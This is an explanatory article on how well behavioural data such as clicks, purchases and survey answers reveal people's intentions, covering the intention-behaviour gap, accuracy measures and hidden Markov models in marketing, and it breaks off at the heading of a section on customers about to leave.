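# How well machines can infer people's intentions from their behaviour

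## What does it mean to infer an intention, and how would we know the inference was right?

Intention inference means estimating what a person plans, wants or feels from records of what the person did. Online shops use it to guess which visitors are about to buy. Psychiatric researchers use it to look for signs of depression in how patients use and carry their phones, and tutoring programs use it to estimate from a pupil's answers and pauses whether the pupil is stuck, bored or dodging the work. The records are called behavioural traces, and they include clicks, purchases, phone locations and typed answers. The thing being estimated is called a latent state, a condition that nobody observes directly but that the people who build the model assume makes some behaviour more likely.

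Predicting what a person will do next is a different task from knowing what the person intends. People confuse the two because a system that predicts correctly has often read the intention correctly too, but a prediction can be right even when the system misreads the intention. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which task it measures.

### One trace and its possible causes

A shopper puts a lamp in an online basket, opens the page on shipping costs, goes back to the lamp, opens the shipping page again and leaves. The shop's log records these five events and their times, and many explanations fit them.

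A shopper who checks the delivery charge for a lamp twice and leaves without buying it could have many reasons. She may have decided to buy the lamp but be waiting for payday, or she may love it but have given it up because delivery costs a third of the price. She may have misread the delivery table the first time, or she may open the shipping page at every shop out of habit, before she has decided anything. She may have been too tired to fill in an address form, or the doorbell may have interrupted her. She may already own the lamp and be wondering what it would cost to send one to her sister.

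The shopper waiting for payday intends to buy. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), a review of the psychological research, defines behavioural intentions as self-instructions or decisions to act. It distinguishes them from goal intentions, which specify an outcome. "I intend to get fit" is a goal intention, while "I intend to exercise five times a week" is a behavioural intention. A fitness app could infer the goal correctly without inferring how the person plans to reach it.

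The shopper who gave up over the delivery charge has a preference, since she would rather have the lamp than not, other things equal, but she has no intention of buying it. People can also intend to do things they would rather not do, such as going to the dentist. The closest thing to a preference that psychologists routinely measure is an attitude, a person's overall evaluation of something. Conner and Norman give an average correlation of 0.51 between attitudes and intentions across 521 tests, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. So liking something and planning to do it are loosely related, even when people report on both themselves.

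A shopper who misreads the delivery table lacks accurate knowledge about delivery. They may still want the lamp and plan to buy it, and they would have bought it if the table had been clearer. Mood isn't directed at a particular object, so a tired shopper who abandons the lamp would have abandoned a toaster just as readily.

Habitual behaviour is easy to predict, but it may not reflect what a person currently intends. Ji and Wood (2007), in *Purchase and Consumption Habits*, followed consumers over time and found that people with established habits of buying fast food, watching television news or taking the bus tended to repeat them whatever they said they intended. A familiar place or time of day can trigger a habit without any decision. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes an inverted U-shaped relationship between people's experience with a behaviour and how well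 their intentions predict it. A little experience makes intentions more stable and more predictive, but past a certain point, more experience makes the behaviour more automatic and intentions less predictive. A long, regular purchase history may therefore let a model forecast purchases very well while providing rather poor evidence of what the customer has recently decided.

Some mental states leave no trace in behaviour. *From Query to Conscience* (2026), a paper on search engines and ethical shopping, reports a survey of 286 people by Azzopardi and Van Der Sluis. Respondents were more likely to call an aspect of a product important than to consider it when buying, and they were least likely to search for information about it. A search log with no queries about factory conditions is therefore weak evidence that the shopper does not care about them.

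The differences matter because each state calls for a different response. Free delivery would win back the shopper who balked at the charge. If the shopper was waiting for payday, the shop would give away money on a sale it was going to make anyway, and the offer wouldn't address an interruption by the doorbell. Statistical tools such as the hidden Markov model, which assumes that people move among a few unobserved states, can estimate the probability of each state, but a human modeller still has to decide which state to call "ready to buy".

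### What researchers check an inference against

Researchers check an inference against a measure they call the ground truth. For intentions and moods, the name overstates how directly the measure captures what a person is thinking or feeling. Researchers can't observe a shopper's intention or mood directly, so they use what she does later, what she says about herself, or the judgement of someone watching her.

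Later behaviour is the easiest check to make and the hardest to fake. The shop waits thirty days and looks at whether she bought the lamp. But what people do doesn't always match what they intended. Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, gives the example of people who fully intend to replace their car within six months and then lose their job, face a large repair at home, or find that the maker has delayed the new model. Others have no such plan until their old car breaks down. People also forget. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot an intended action after five seconds, and 24% did when the experimenters divided their attention. A model that had inferred all these people's intentions correctly would still be marked wrong on each of them, and on every shopper who bought the lamp somewhere else.

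Self-report gets closer to the intention itself, since the shopper knows things about her plans that no log contains. *Stated intentions and purchase behavior* (Sun and Morwitz, 2010) describes several weaknesses familiar from survey research: respondents overreport behaviour that looks good, exaggerate their interest in new technology, favour the first option on a list, and sometimes, when a question takes effort, give an answer unrelated to what they think.

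Results can differ greatly depending on whether behaviour is self-reported or recorded. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) cites earlier reviews in which people's intentions and their sense of control over the behaviour together explained 26% of the variance in physical activity (the spread between more and less active people) when participants reported their own activity. The figure was 12% when activity was measured objectively. Across a wider range of behaviours, it fell from 31% to 20%. Part of the apparent link between intention and behaviour probably arises because the same people report both.

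An observer's label might come from a trained coder who watches a pupil briefly and writes down "bored", or from a clinician who interviews a patient. The coder's label does not depend on the pupil's candour or self-knowledge, but the coder, much like the machine, has only behaviour to go on. A detector (a model trained to flag a state from behavioural traces) learns from such labels to reproduce the coder's guess. Measuring how often two coders agree helps to catch carelessness, but both may still mark a pupil as bored when she is staring out of the window because she is working out the problem.

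### Reading an accuracy figure

Accuracy measures all start by comparing a model's output with the ground truth. For example, a shop might run a detector on 1,000 visits, 50 of which end in a purchase.

| | Bought | Did not buy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a buyer | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real buyers that the detector flagged, 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-buyers that it left unflagged, 870 out of 950, or about 92%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged visitors who bought, 40 out of 120, or 33%. Two in three flags are therefore false alarms, even though the detector's sensitivity and specificity both seem good.

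Positive predictive value is low here because few visitors buy. If half of all visitors bought, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, it would rise to about 90%. If only 5 in 1,000 bought, it would drop below 5%. A detector that does well in a sample where half the people have the condition can therefore be close to useless in a population where few do.

Overall accuracy, the share of all visits that the detector classified correctly, is 91% in the table. Predicting that nobody buys would score 95%. This is a baseline, the score of a simple strategy that a model has to beat to show it has learned something. The detector scores below the baseline on overall accuracy, but it is still useful because it finds 40 buyers and the baseline strategy finds none. The right baseline therefore depends on the job. For a shop with customer records, a more demanding one would be to predict that people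 who bought last month will buy again.

Most detectors give each visit a score, and the shop decides how high a score must be to flag the visit. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the scores separate buyers from non-buyers without fixing that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen buyer has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-buyer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the flags in the table were the only scores, and ties counted as half, the AUC would be 0.86. The AUC can be this high when the positive predictive value is 33% because it compares one buyer with one non-buyer and does not depend on how many of each there are.

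A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Among visits scored at 30%, about 30 in 100 should end in a purchase. Halving every score would ruin a well-calibrated model's calibration but leave its AUC unchanged, because the visits would stay in the same order. Calibration matters most when someone acts on the number itself, for instance when a shop weighs the cost of a discount against the chance of a sale.

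None of these measures can show whether the table's column headings are correct. If the heading "bought" were changed to "intended to buy", the results would still be 80% and 0.86. Whether that change is justified depends on how closely actions follow intentions.

### How closely people do what they say they intend

For about fifty years, psychologists have asked people what they intend to do and later checked what they did. No machine has to guess the intentions in these studies, so the results give a rough idea of how well a machine could predict behaviour if it could infer perfectly what people would say they intend.

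The best-known figure comes from Paschal Sheeran's 2002 synthesis of ten meta-analyses, which covered 422 studies. Sheeran and Webb report that the average correlation between intention and later behaviour was 0.53. Squaring that correlation shows that intention accounts for 28% of the variance in behaviour. This is a large effect by the conventions of psychology, but it leaves 72% of the variance unaccounted for.

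Newer estimates are lower. Conner and Norman's 2025 review found a correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies, which accounts for about 18% of the variance. In the 239 studies that adjusted for past behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.22. The adjusted figure is more relevant to machines, which usually have plenty of data on past behaviour. People's statements still add information to that record, but much less than the unadjusted correlation suggests.

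The correlation between intention and behaviour varies widely around these averages, and the most dependable source of the variation is whether the intention lasts. In seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation was 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable and 0.27 among people whose intentions changed. Some of the mismatch between intention and behaviour therefore arises because people act on a newer intention than the one the researcher recorded.

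A correlation between intentions and actions cannot show that intentions cause actions, since someone who already exercises will both plan to exercise and do it. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore gathered 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions relative to a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

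Even that may overstate how much intentions affect behaviour. In 15 further experiments in the same meta-analysis, the treatments hardly changed intentions (0.07), yet behaviour still changed by 0.20, so treatments evidently also affect behaviour in other ways. Later reviews of narrower fields disagree with one another. *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour* (McDermott, Oliver and colleagues, 2016) found that a change of 0.64 in intention went with a change of 0.41 in behaviour. An earlier review it cites, of physical activity alone, found changes of 0.45 in intention and only 0.15 in behaviour.

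Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013), in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, pooled ten studies with 3,899 participants and sorted people by whether they intended to meet public health guidelines for exercise and whether they then did. About 42% intended to and did, 36% intended to but did not, 21% neither intended to nor did, and 2% met the guidelines without intending to. So nearly half of those who intended to meet the guidelines failed to. The paper gives this figure as 46% in its results and 48% in its summary.

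Almost all of the mismatch comes from people who meant to act and did not, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". People rarely exercise without intending to, so a workout is strong evidence of an intention to work out, even though an intention is only weak evidence that a workout will follow. This may not hold for other behaviour. Exercise takes effort, whereas people tend to do the habitual things that Ji and Wood studied, like taking the usual bus, without having resolved to.

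### Asking people what they plan to buy

Firms have a commercial interest in the same gap. Morwitz reports that in a 1989 study, 70 to 90 percent of market research suppliers' clients said they regularly measured and used purchase intentions. Respondents usually rate how likely they are to buy a product within a given number of months, choosing one of five answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". Managers use the answers to decide whether to launch a product and to forecast sales. Researchers have known since at least 1959 that these answers predict purchases imperfectly.

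Sun and Morwitz say that the average stated intention differs systematically from the proportion of people who eventually buy, so errors caused by events such as losing a job or having a car break down do not cancel out in a large sample. Their statistical model is useful because it splits this gap into parts that a single correlation combines.

One part lies between what respondents intend and what they report. The model gives each respondent a true intention level and also a stock answer, which she might offer whatever her true intention. In the version for exaggerated answers she reports whichever is higher. Write π_j for the probability that her stock answer is level j. Then

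P(reports j) = π_j × P(true level is j or lower) + P(stock answer is below j) × P(true level is j).

Under Sun and Morwitz's formula, a shopper whose true intention is "may or may not buy" but whose polite stock answer is "probably will buy" reports the stock answer. They claim only that the formula captures the tendency to overstate, not that anyone's mind works this way.

Another part of the gap arises because circumstances, such as income and price, change between the survey and the purchase. The model sets the pull towards buying equal to β × (the pull at the time of the survey) + λ × (the change in circumstances since). For example, someone who honestly said they wouldn't buy a product may buy it after a 30% price cut. The model represents the rest of the gap as a correlation between the unexplained parts of intention and purchase, which allows for a product being out of stock or a search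 taking more effort than the buyer expected. On data about cars and personal computers, the combined model predicted individual purchases better than earlier models that left out some of these parts.

Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997), in *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, looked for what makes intentions data more or less accurate, so that managers could use the data better. The kind of product is one such factor. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, found a linear relation between stated intention and purchase for durable goods, so each step up the scale corresponds to about the same increase in purchases. For branded packaged goods the relation is nonlinear, and the size of the increase depends on where the step falls on the scale.

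Novelty and delay also affect whether people act on their intentions. Alexander (2008), in *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using*, scored 28 entertainment and communication products for how new they seemed to consumers, asked people which they intended to acquire within six months, and then followed up. People carried out their intentions less often for really new products, which would let them do things they could not easily do before, than for improved versions of familiar ones. The difference was weak soon after the survey and grew with time. Because the share of people who say they "definitely will buy" and then do so varies, a model trained to predict that answer for one product would need recalibrating before anyone used it to forecast purchases of another.

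### When the question changes the behaviour

Surveys have a further problem as a source of ground truth, because asking people whether they intend to do something makes them somewhat more likely to do it. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues pooled 116 tests in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (2015) and found a small average effect of 0.24 of a standard deviation. Individual results can look dramatic. In one experiment they describe, students who had answered a question about their intention to exercise reported exercising at a rate of 26% two months later, compared with 14% among students who had not.

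The effect has no settled explanation. The question might make people more aware of their attitude, make them uncomfortable about past lapses, or lead them to rehearse the act mentally. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations in the pooled data. They found larger effects for easy and socially approved behaviour, and among students. In some studies, the question made people who already disliked the behaviour less likely to do it.

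A shop that surveys a thousand visitors to check its model's inferences also influences those visitors, so their later purchases no longer show what they would have done unasked. Stated intentions may also look like better predictors than they are, because the survey has brought behaviour into line with the answers. A remedy described in an article on MarketingProfs, a website for marketers, is to compare the surveyed visitors with a control group that is never asked. Sun and Morwitz's model also allows a test, since β should stay close to 1 if measuring intentions does not change purchases. A pop-up that asks "Are you planning to buy today?" has the same problem as a survey. Inferring intentions silently from clicks avoids it, but the shop never hears from the person.

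### Right about the action, wrong about the intention

Suppose a machine could read everyone's stated intention to exercise perfectly, and predicted that each person would do as intended. By the exercise figures from Rhodes and de Bruijn, it would identify 95% of the people who went on to exercise, but only 54% of the people it predicted would exercise would do so. Its predictions would be right for about 62% of people overall, compared with about 56% for the baseline rule "nobody will exercise enough". An engineer who checked only these predictions could reasonably conclude that the machine had learned very little, even though it had read every intention correctly.

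Suppose a machine correctly predicts every workout, and someone relabels its output as "intends to exercise". It scores 100% when tested against later behaviour, and the new label is nearly always correct for the people who do exercise. But it wrongly labels 36 of every 78 people who intended to exercise as not intending to. These people had decided to exercise but then forgot, ran out of time or changed their minds on the day, and a reminder might have helped them.

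## How does a latent-state model get from behaviour to a hidden state?

The usual tool is the hidden Markov model (HMM), in which people move among a few latent states and behave differently in each. Netzer, Ebbes and Bijmolt (2016), in *Hidden Markov Models in Marketing*, trace it to work by the mathematician Leonard Baum and co-authors in the late 1960s. Researchers used it for speech recognition long before they used it in marketing. The same mathematics now has many uses. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) treats drivers' intentions as the hidden states, and tutoring programs use a close relative called Bayesian knowledge tracing.

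### The parts of the model

Suppose a shop's model has two states, "browsing" and "buying". A shopper in the buying state is on her way to a purchase, though she may not have made it yet. The model needs three sets of probabilities.

- **Initial probabilities** give the chance of each state before the visit starts. Here the chance of buying is 0.10.
- **Transition probabilities** give the chance of changing state from one page view to the next. Buying persists with probability 0.8, and browsing turns into buying with probability 0.1.
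- **Emission probabilities** describe what people do in each state. A buyer's next page is the shipping page with probability 0.40, a browser's with probability 0.05.

The model assumes that the shopper's next state depends only on her current one, and that each page view depends only on her state at that moment. These assumptions shorten the arithmetic because the model doesn't have to keep a separate count of how often she has looked at the lamp. Its only record of what her earlier clicks revealed is one number, the current probability that she is buying.

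### Updating the estimate, page by page

After every page view the model updates that number in two steps, which statisticians call filtering. It first allows for the chance that the shopper has changed state:

predicted(j) = sum over all states i of P(she was in i) × P(i turns into j)

It then weighs each state by how well it explains the page she opened:

P(she is in j now) = P(page | j) × predicted(j) ÷ sum over all states k of P(page | k) × predicted(k)

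Before the first page view, the predicted probability of buying is 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.17. She then opens the shipping page. The weight for buying is 0.17 × 0.40 = 0.068, and the weight for browsing is 0.83 × 0.05 = 0.0415. The probability of buying is the first weight divided by the sum of both, 0.068 ÷ 0.1095, or about 0.62. If she opens the shipping page again next, the prediction step first lowers 0.62 to 0.53, because buyers sometimes go back to browsing, and the new evidence then raises it to about 0.90.

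The lamp shopper went back to the lamp's page between her two looks at the shipping page. Going back counts mildly against buying, since people who are only browsing open pages other than the shipping page more often than buyers do. The probability that she is a buyer falls from 0.62 to 0.42 when she returns to the lamp, then rises to 0.84 when she looks at the shipping page again.

The second step depends on the ratio between the emission probabilities. Buyers are eight times as likely as browsers to open the shipping page, so each view multiplies the odds of buying by eight. If browsers opened it with probability 0.15, the ratio would be under three, and the probability of buying after the first view would be only 0.35. For the shopper who opens the shipping page at every shop out of habit, the ratio is one, so her opening it is no evidence that she will buy. The model would still give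 her a probability of 0.62 unless it had a separate emission probability for her.

The initial probability matters too, and modellers can set it in several ways. Netzer and colleagues describe a study of a new drug that assumed every doctor started in the lowest prescribing state, because nobody could have prescribed the drug before its launch. Modellers can also use the long-run share of time in a state that the transition probabilities imply. In the shop that share is one third, and a visit that started at that probability would reach 0.80 after one shipping page.

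Filtering uses only what has happened so far. A researcher looking back over a finished visit can also use what came later, which is called smoothing. Given both shipping pages, the probability that the shopper was already buying at the first one rises from 0.62 to 0.86. A shop that wants to act while the shopper is still on that first page has only the 0.62 estimate.

These probabilities cover only the states that the modeller included. The probabilities of browsing and buying must add up to one, so a shopper who loves the lamp but decides against it after seeing the delivery charge still gets a high probability of buying, because she opened the shipping page and buyers do that more often than browsers.

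### Where the probabilities come from

In practice, the shop has to estimate these numbers from its logs. It usually chooses the values with the highest likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the behaviour in the logs. For two shipping pages in a row, the likelihood is about 0.026. Computing it directly would mean adding up a probability for every possible sequence of states, and a visit of 20 pages has over a million sequences. The filtering steps give the same total in 20 short updates, because the likelihood is the product of their denominators.

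The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and searches for the probabilities that maximise the likelihood. In the expectation step, it uses smoothing to work out how probable each state was at every page view. In the maximisation step, it treats those probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates the model. If the buying probabilities over all page views sum to 1,000, and 380 of that falls on shipping pages, the new estimate of the probability that a buyer's page view is a shipping page is 0.38. The transition probabilities come from similar counts of moves between states. The two steps repeat until the likelihood stops improving.

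EM can settle on parameter values that fit the data better than any nearby values but aren't the best overall. The standard precaution is to run it from many starting guesses and keep the best result. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) used 150 random starting points for each model they fitted in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*.

Bayesian sampling produces a large collection of plausible parameter sets instead of one best set. The modeller first chooses a prior distribution for the parameters. The sampler then repeatedly proposes a change to the parameters and accepts or rejects it, using a rule that makes parameter sets appear in proportion to their probability given the data. Another version alternates between drawing the hidden states and drawing the parameters. In both versions, the spread of the draws shows how uncertain the estimates are.

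Netzer and colleagues recommend Bayesian estimation when the data cover many customers, although it takes longer to run. It can give each customer her own transition probabilities while assuming that they come from a common distribution, so the estimates for a customer with four visits also draw on the other customers' data. A model that gives every customer the same probabilities confuses differences between customers with changes in individual customers over time. In Netzer and colleagues' example, one group of customers never changes state and another stays in the same state with probability 0.6. A single transition matrix for both groups falls between the two, so it makes the first group look changeable and the second look steadier than it is.

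### Extending the model

#### Transitions that depend on what the firm does

Shops want to move people from browsing to buying, so marketing models often let the transition probabilities depend on the firm's actions. A common form is

P(browsing turns into buying) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × offer))

where "offer" is 1 if the shopper saw an offer and 0 if not. With a = −2.2 the probability is 0.10 without an offer, and with b = 0.8 it is about 0.20 with one. A shopper who saw the offer before her first page would then reach 0.74 after one shipping page.

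But if the offer were free delivery, browsers would open the shipping page out of curiosity. If they did so with probability 0.15, the same page view would give only 0.48. The modeller has to decide whether an offer changes the state, the behaviour within a state, or both. Netzer and colleagues suggest putting actions with a lasting effect in the transitions and actions with a passing effect in the emissions. This is sensible, but it assumes that the modeller already knows which actions have a lasting effect. And if the shop sends offers mainly to people who already seem close to buying, b will be too large as a measure of what the offers cause.

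Lan, Kallus and Chou (2026), in *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes*, avoid that last problem at Netflix by fitting the HMM only to behaviour from before an experiment and then assigning the treatment at random. They also show why it is risky to treat each person as being in their most likely state. In one of their simulations, a treatment had effects of −1, 0 and 1 in three equally common states, and the most likely state was the right one 80% of the time. Grouping 50,000 people by their most likely state gave a typical error of 0.25 in the estimated effects, because each group included people from the other two states. The researchers instead treated the effect among people with a given history as an average of the three state effects, weighted by the probability of each state, and solved for the three effects. This reduced the error to 0.02. The method works only if the effect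 doesn't depend on a person's history once their state is known.

#### States with a memory of their duration

In a basic HMM, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the person has been in it. If a shopper has a 0.8 chance of staying in the buying state after each page view, the chance that a spell of buying lasts exactly k page views is 0.2 × 0.8^(k−1). The average spell is five pages, but the most common length is one page, and a shopper who has been buying for thirty pages is no more likely to stop than one who has just begun. This is a poor fit for activities like filling in an order form or waiting for payday, which are more likely to end the longer they have gone on.

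A hidden semi-Markov model gives each state its own distribution of durations, but it requires much more computation. Pohle and colleagues point out that an ordinary HMM can approximate such a model arbitrarily closely if it has enough extra states. This is useful for forecasting, but it makes it harder to determine the number of states.

#### Learned vectors in place of named states

Neural networks can replace a short list of states with a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. *Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users* (David, 2025) did this for 2,058 people who had each answered many survey questions. One network, the encoder, turned a person's answers into a probability distribution over vectors, and another, the decoder, tried to reconstruct the answers from the vector. The vector describes a stable characteristic of the person, so unlike an HMM state it does not change from moment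 to moment. David found mostly gradual variation between people and only weak clusters, so there is reason to doubt that a few discrete types would have described them well.

Vectors can also represent the probabilities that filtering computes. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports training a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on sequences from a three-state HMM. The network's internal activity contained, in a simple linear form, the probabilities that filtering would assign to the three states. The researchers could recognise them because they had written the HMM themselves, but human behaviour comes with no known model to check against.

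### How many states?

Adding a state never worsens a model's best fit to the data it was built on, so modellers need a penalty for complexity. The two best-known criteria are

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log T

where L is the likelihood, p the number of parameters and T the number of observations. The lowest score wins. With 5,000 observations, an extra parameter costs 2 points under AIC and about 8.5 under BIC.

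Pohle and colleagues tested these criteria, and a third called the integrated completed likelihood (ICL), on data simulated with two hidden states. ICL favours states whose behaviour overlaps little. Most of the scenarios included a realistic complication that the fitted models did not account for. The table gives the percentage of 100 data sets in which each criterion chose two states.

| What the fitted model ignored | AIC | BIC | ICL |
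|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37 | 100 | 100 |
| A few outliers (0.5% of observations) | 0 | 30 | 58 |
| Changes with the time of day | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Differences between individuals | 3 | 79 | 96 |
| States with a memory of their duration | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) chooses the right number of hidden states when the model is correct, but it often chooses too many when the model is even slightly wrong, and real behaviour always departs from the model somehow. The extra states account for patterns the model left out. In a shop, a third state might reflect only that customers behave differently in the evening. The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) may avoid these extra states, but it does badly when two real states produce similar behaviour. Pohle and colleagues, who work mainly on animal movement, give resting and foraging as an example. Browsing for pleasure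 and comparing prices before a purchase could easily be another.

They doubt that any formal rule can determine the number of states, and advise researchers to combine the criteria with knowledge of the subject and checks on where the model fits badly. They accept a wrong number of states if it improves the fit and the model is used only for forecasting, but not if researchers want to interpret the states.

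At Netflix, Lan and colleagues compared models with two to seven states by how well they predicted later behaviour in accounts not used to fit them. Going from four states to five improved the score by 0.0072 per observed day, while a sixth state added 0.0018 and a seventh 0.0020. They chose five, which is reasonable, but the score was still improving at seven states, and their theory requires the number to be correct. If it is wrong, each estimated effect becomes a blend of the effects in the true states.

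A single score can also hide trade-offs. *‘Children of the HMM’*, a study of daily viewing on the streaming site Hulu, compared models on several features of the data that managers care about. Only models that let viewers move back and forth between states reproduced streaks of viewing, but simpler models forecast better.

### One number of states for everyone

Marketing models commonly let customers differ in their transition probabilities but assume they all have the same number of states. In *Heterogeneity in HMM*, Padilla, Montoya and Netzer (2019) investigated what goes wrong when the number of states also differs between customers. They simulated 500 customers. Some moved among three states, with purchase probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the others moved between only the lower two.

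The selection criteria favoured three states even when 95% of the customers had two. The third state is needed to describe the customers who sometimes buy almost every time, and a three-state model can still roughly describe everyone else.

For customers who have only two states, the model's third state has no definite meaning. Such a customer may never enter it, in which case any purchase probability and any chance of leaving it fit her data equally well. Or the third state may duplicate one of her real ones, in which case many ways of dividing her time between the two copies fit equally well. Collecting more data on her does not help, because all these versions of the model predict the same purchases.

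The model also misestimates customers who do have three states, because it pulls everyone's estimates towards a common average. In the simulation, three-state customers had a 0.85 probability of staying in the top state from one period to the next. The model estimated this probability at 0.73 when they made up half the sample and at 0.49 when they made up 5%. A manager who read that output would wrongly conclude that the firm was failing to keep its best customers.

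Padilla and colleagues propose a mixture model, which fits HMMs with one, two and three states together and estimates which one each customer follows. When the groups were equal in size, it recovered the persistence of the top state almost exactly (0.845) and put 82% of customers in the right group. It classified 67 of the 250 three-state customers as two-state, but only 24 two-state customers as three-state.

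They then applied both models to 300 players of an online role-playing game, where nobody knows the true number of states. The mixture model put about 75% of players in the three-state group, 19% in the two-state group and 6% in a group with no changes of state. It was better at identifying players who had stopped playing, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.83 for the other model. Its average error for the number of people playing each day was also smaller, but the two models' uncertainty intervals overlapped heavily. In the "low" state, a two-state player had a 19% chance of playing on a given day, while a three-state player had a 2.5% chance and had nearly quit. A single model would have given both players the same label.

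### What licenses a state's name?

If the modeller swaps the labels "browsing" and "buying", along with all the probabilities attached to them, the model fits exactly as well as before, because the likelihood doesn't depend on the states' names. In Bayesian sampling, the labels can swap partway through a run, which is called label switching. Modellers often prevent this by imposing an order on the states, as Padilla and colleagues did when they ranked states by purchase probability. Such a ranking justifies calling the top state the "state with the most purchases", but calling it "ready to buy" requires further argument.

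Researchers name most states by looking at what people do in them. Lan and colleagues describe their Netflix states as moods, and introduce the idea with the example of a nostalgic state in which members return to familiar programmes. They gave the fitted states more cautious labels, such as "mostly inactive" and "rewatch-heavy". The data support the cautious labels, because the model fits equally well whether a member watches a film for the fifth time out of nostalgia or because a young child asked for it.

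A stronger method ties the hidden state to a measure from outside the behavioural traces. In *Using Social Network Activity Data to Identify and Target Job Seekers*, Ebbes and Netzer (2022) wanted to identify which users of a professional network were looking for work. They built some users' survey answers about job seeking into the HMM, so the state was observed for those users at the times the answers covered. The "job seeking" state therefore means roughly what people mean when they say they are looking for a job. It also inherits the usual weaknesses of self-report, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't.

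Learned vectors are harder to name, because their individual numbers have no fixed meaning. David notes that the axes could be rotated or rescaled and the new numbers would describe the same people equally well. David still singled out dimension 33, the most prominent, and compared people at its two extremes. Those at the high end gave about 63 more strong answers ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree") and 73 fewer neutral ones, and David called the dimension "opinion strength and decisiveness". The difference is large and statistically solid. However, David based the name on the same answers that produced the vector, and some people choose the ends of a scale whatever they think, so "uses the ends of the scale" would fit the evidence just as well.

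A check from November 2026, *PsyWorld* (Qin, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), used questionnaires that measure psychological characteristics directly. Its 313 participants answered questions on matters such as stress, anxiety and depression, then moved through the rooms of a virtual environment collecting coins. During training, one network assigned the latest change in a person's situation to the nearest of 128 learned vectors, or codes. Another network learned to predict the code from what was known beforehand, including the questionnaire answers. On 48 people who were not in the training data, the full model predicted the next type of action correctly 90.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for always guessing the most common action.

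The researchers then tested whether people who used a particular code more often also scored higher or lower on any of the questionnaires. With 19 codes in use and seven scales, there were 133 tests, of which about seven would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. No correlation was significant after the researchers corrected for this. The correlations that had looked significant before the correction were only between about 0.11 and 0.19 in size. Qin and colleagues therefore decline to name the codes after traits or symptoms.

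The codes may still have psychological meaning despite this result. With about 300 people per test, a single correlation had to reach roughly 0.2 to remain significant after the correction, so the tests could have missed weaker links. Most of the scales also measure lasting tendencies, while the codes describe changes from one moment to the next, so a code might track a passing state that no questionnaire measured. But the model hardly needed the codes to choose the most likely next action. A version without them was right 90.1% of the time.

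## How accurately have models read customers?

Marketing researchers have been fitting latent-state models to data on real customers for more than twenty years. They usually check the results against whether the customers went on to buy, donate or leave. Ebbes and Netzer are an exception, because they asked users of a professional network whether they were looking for a job. Most accuracy figures from this field therefore describe predictions of behaviour, even when the researchers call the latent state an intent.

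### Buyers and donors

Much of the later work on clicks builds on the model in *Modeling online browsing and path analysis using clickstream data* (Montgomery et al., 2004). The model used records from a major online bookseller to predict visitors' paths through the site. It needed information about earlier pages to predict these paths well, and simpler models, including one that used only the current page, did poorly. After six page views, the model predicted purchasers with more than 40% accuracy, compared with 7% without any information about the path.

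That 40% concerns purchasers only. It can't be the share of all visits classified correctly, because if 7% of visits end in a purchase, predicting that nobody buys is right 93% of the time. The abstract's wording allows two meanings. The figure could be sensitivity, meaning that by the sixth page the model had picked out more than 40% of eventual buyers, or positive predictive value, meaning that more than 40% of the visitors it picked out went on to buy. The 7% benchmark fits both, because a shop that flagged 7% of its visitors at random would find 7% of the buyers, and 7% of the people it flagged would buy. "Purchasers can be predicted" sounds slightly more like sensitivity, and in that case the number of false alarms is unknown.

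On either reading, the path carries a lot of information about who will buy, but it is harder to tell how much of that information concerns intention. By the sixth page, some buyers may already have put a book in the basket and started typing their address, so a rule that flagged everyone at the checkout might find many of them too. Comparing the model with a benchmark that ignores the path can't rule this out.

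Netzer, Lattin and Srinivasan (2008), in *A Hidden Markov Model of Customer Relationship Dynamics*, studied slower changes, treating a university's alumni as customers and their donations as purchases. The model estimated each person's probability of being in each of three relationship states, which affected how they gave. It also allowed contact with the university, such as a reunion, to change the chance of moving between states. The model predicted better than the alternatives on data held back from the fitting.

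The link between reunions and giving is weaker evidence that attending causes people to give. Alumni choose whether to attend, and those already growing fonder of their old university are probably more likely to go. The model could forecast donations well even if persuading more people to attend would raise no extra money.

Some recent work makes bolder claims about what the hidden state is. Gao, Melero-Polo and Sese (2025), in *The role of customer experience dimensions in expanding customer–firm relationships*, fitted a hidden Markov model to four years of data on 12,496 Spanish telecom customers. They describe the hidden state as a "state of mind", a willingness to strengthen ties with the company. The model infers it from whether customers buy additional services, use existing ones more, adopt new ones or upgrade. But a customer may upgrade her broadband because her children have started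 streaming films. The model would count the upgrade as evidence of a closer relationship, even if her view of the company had not changed.

### Shoppers about to leave

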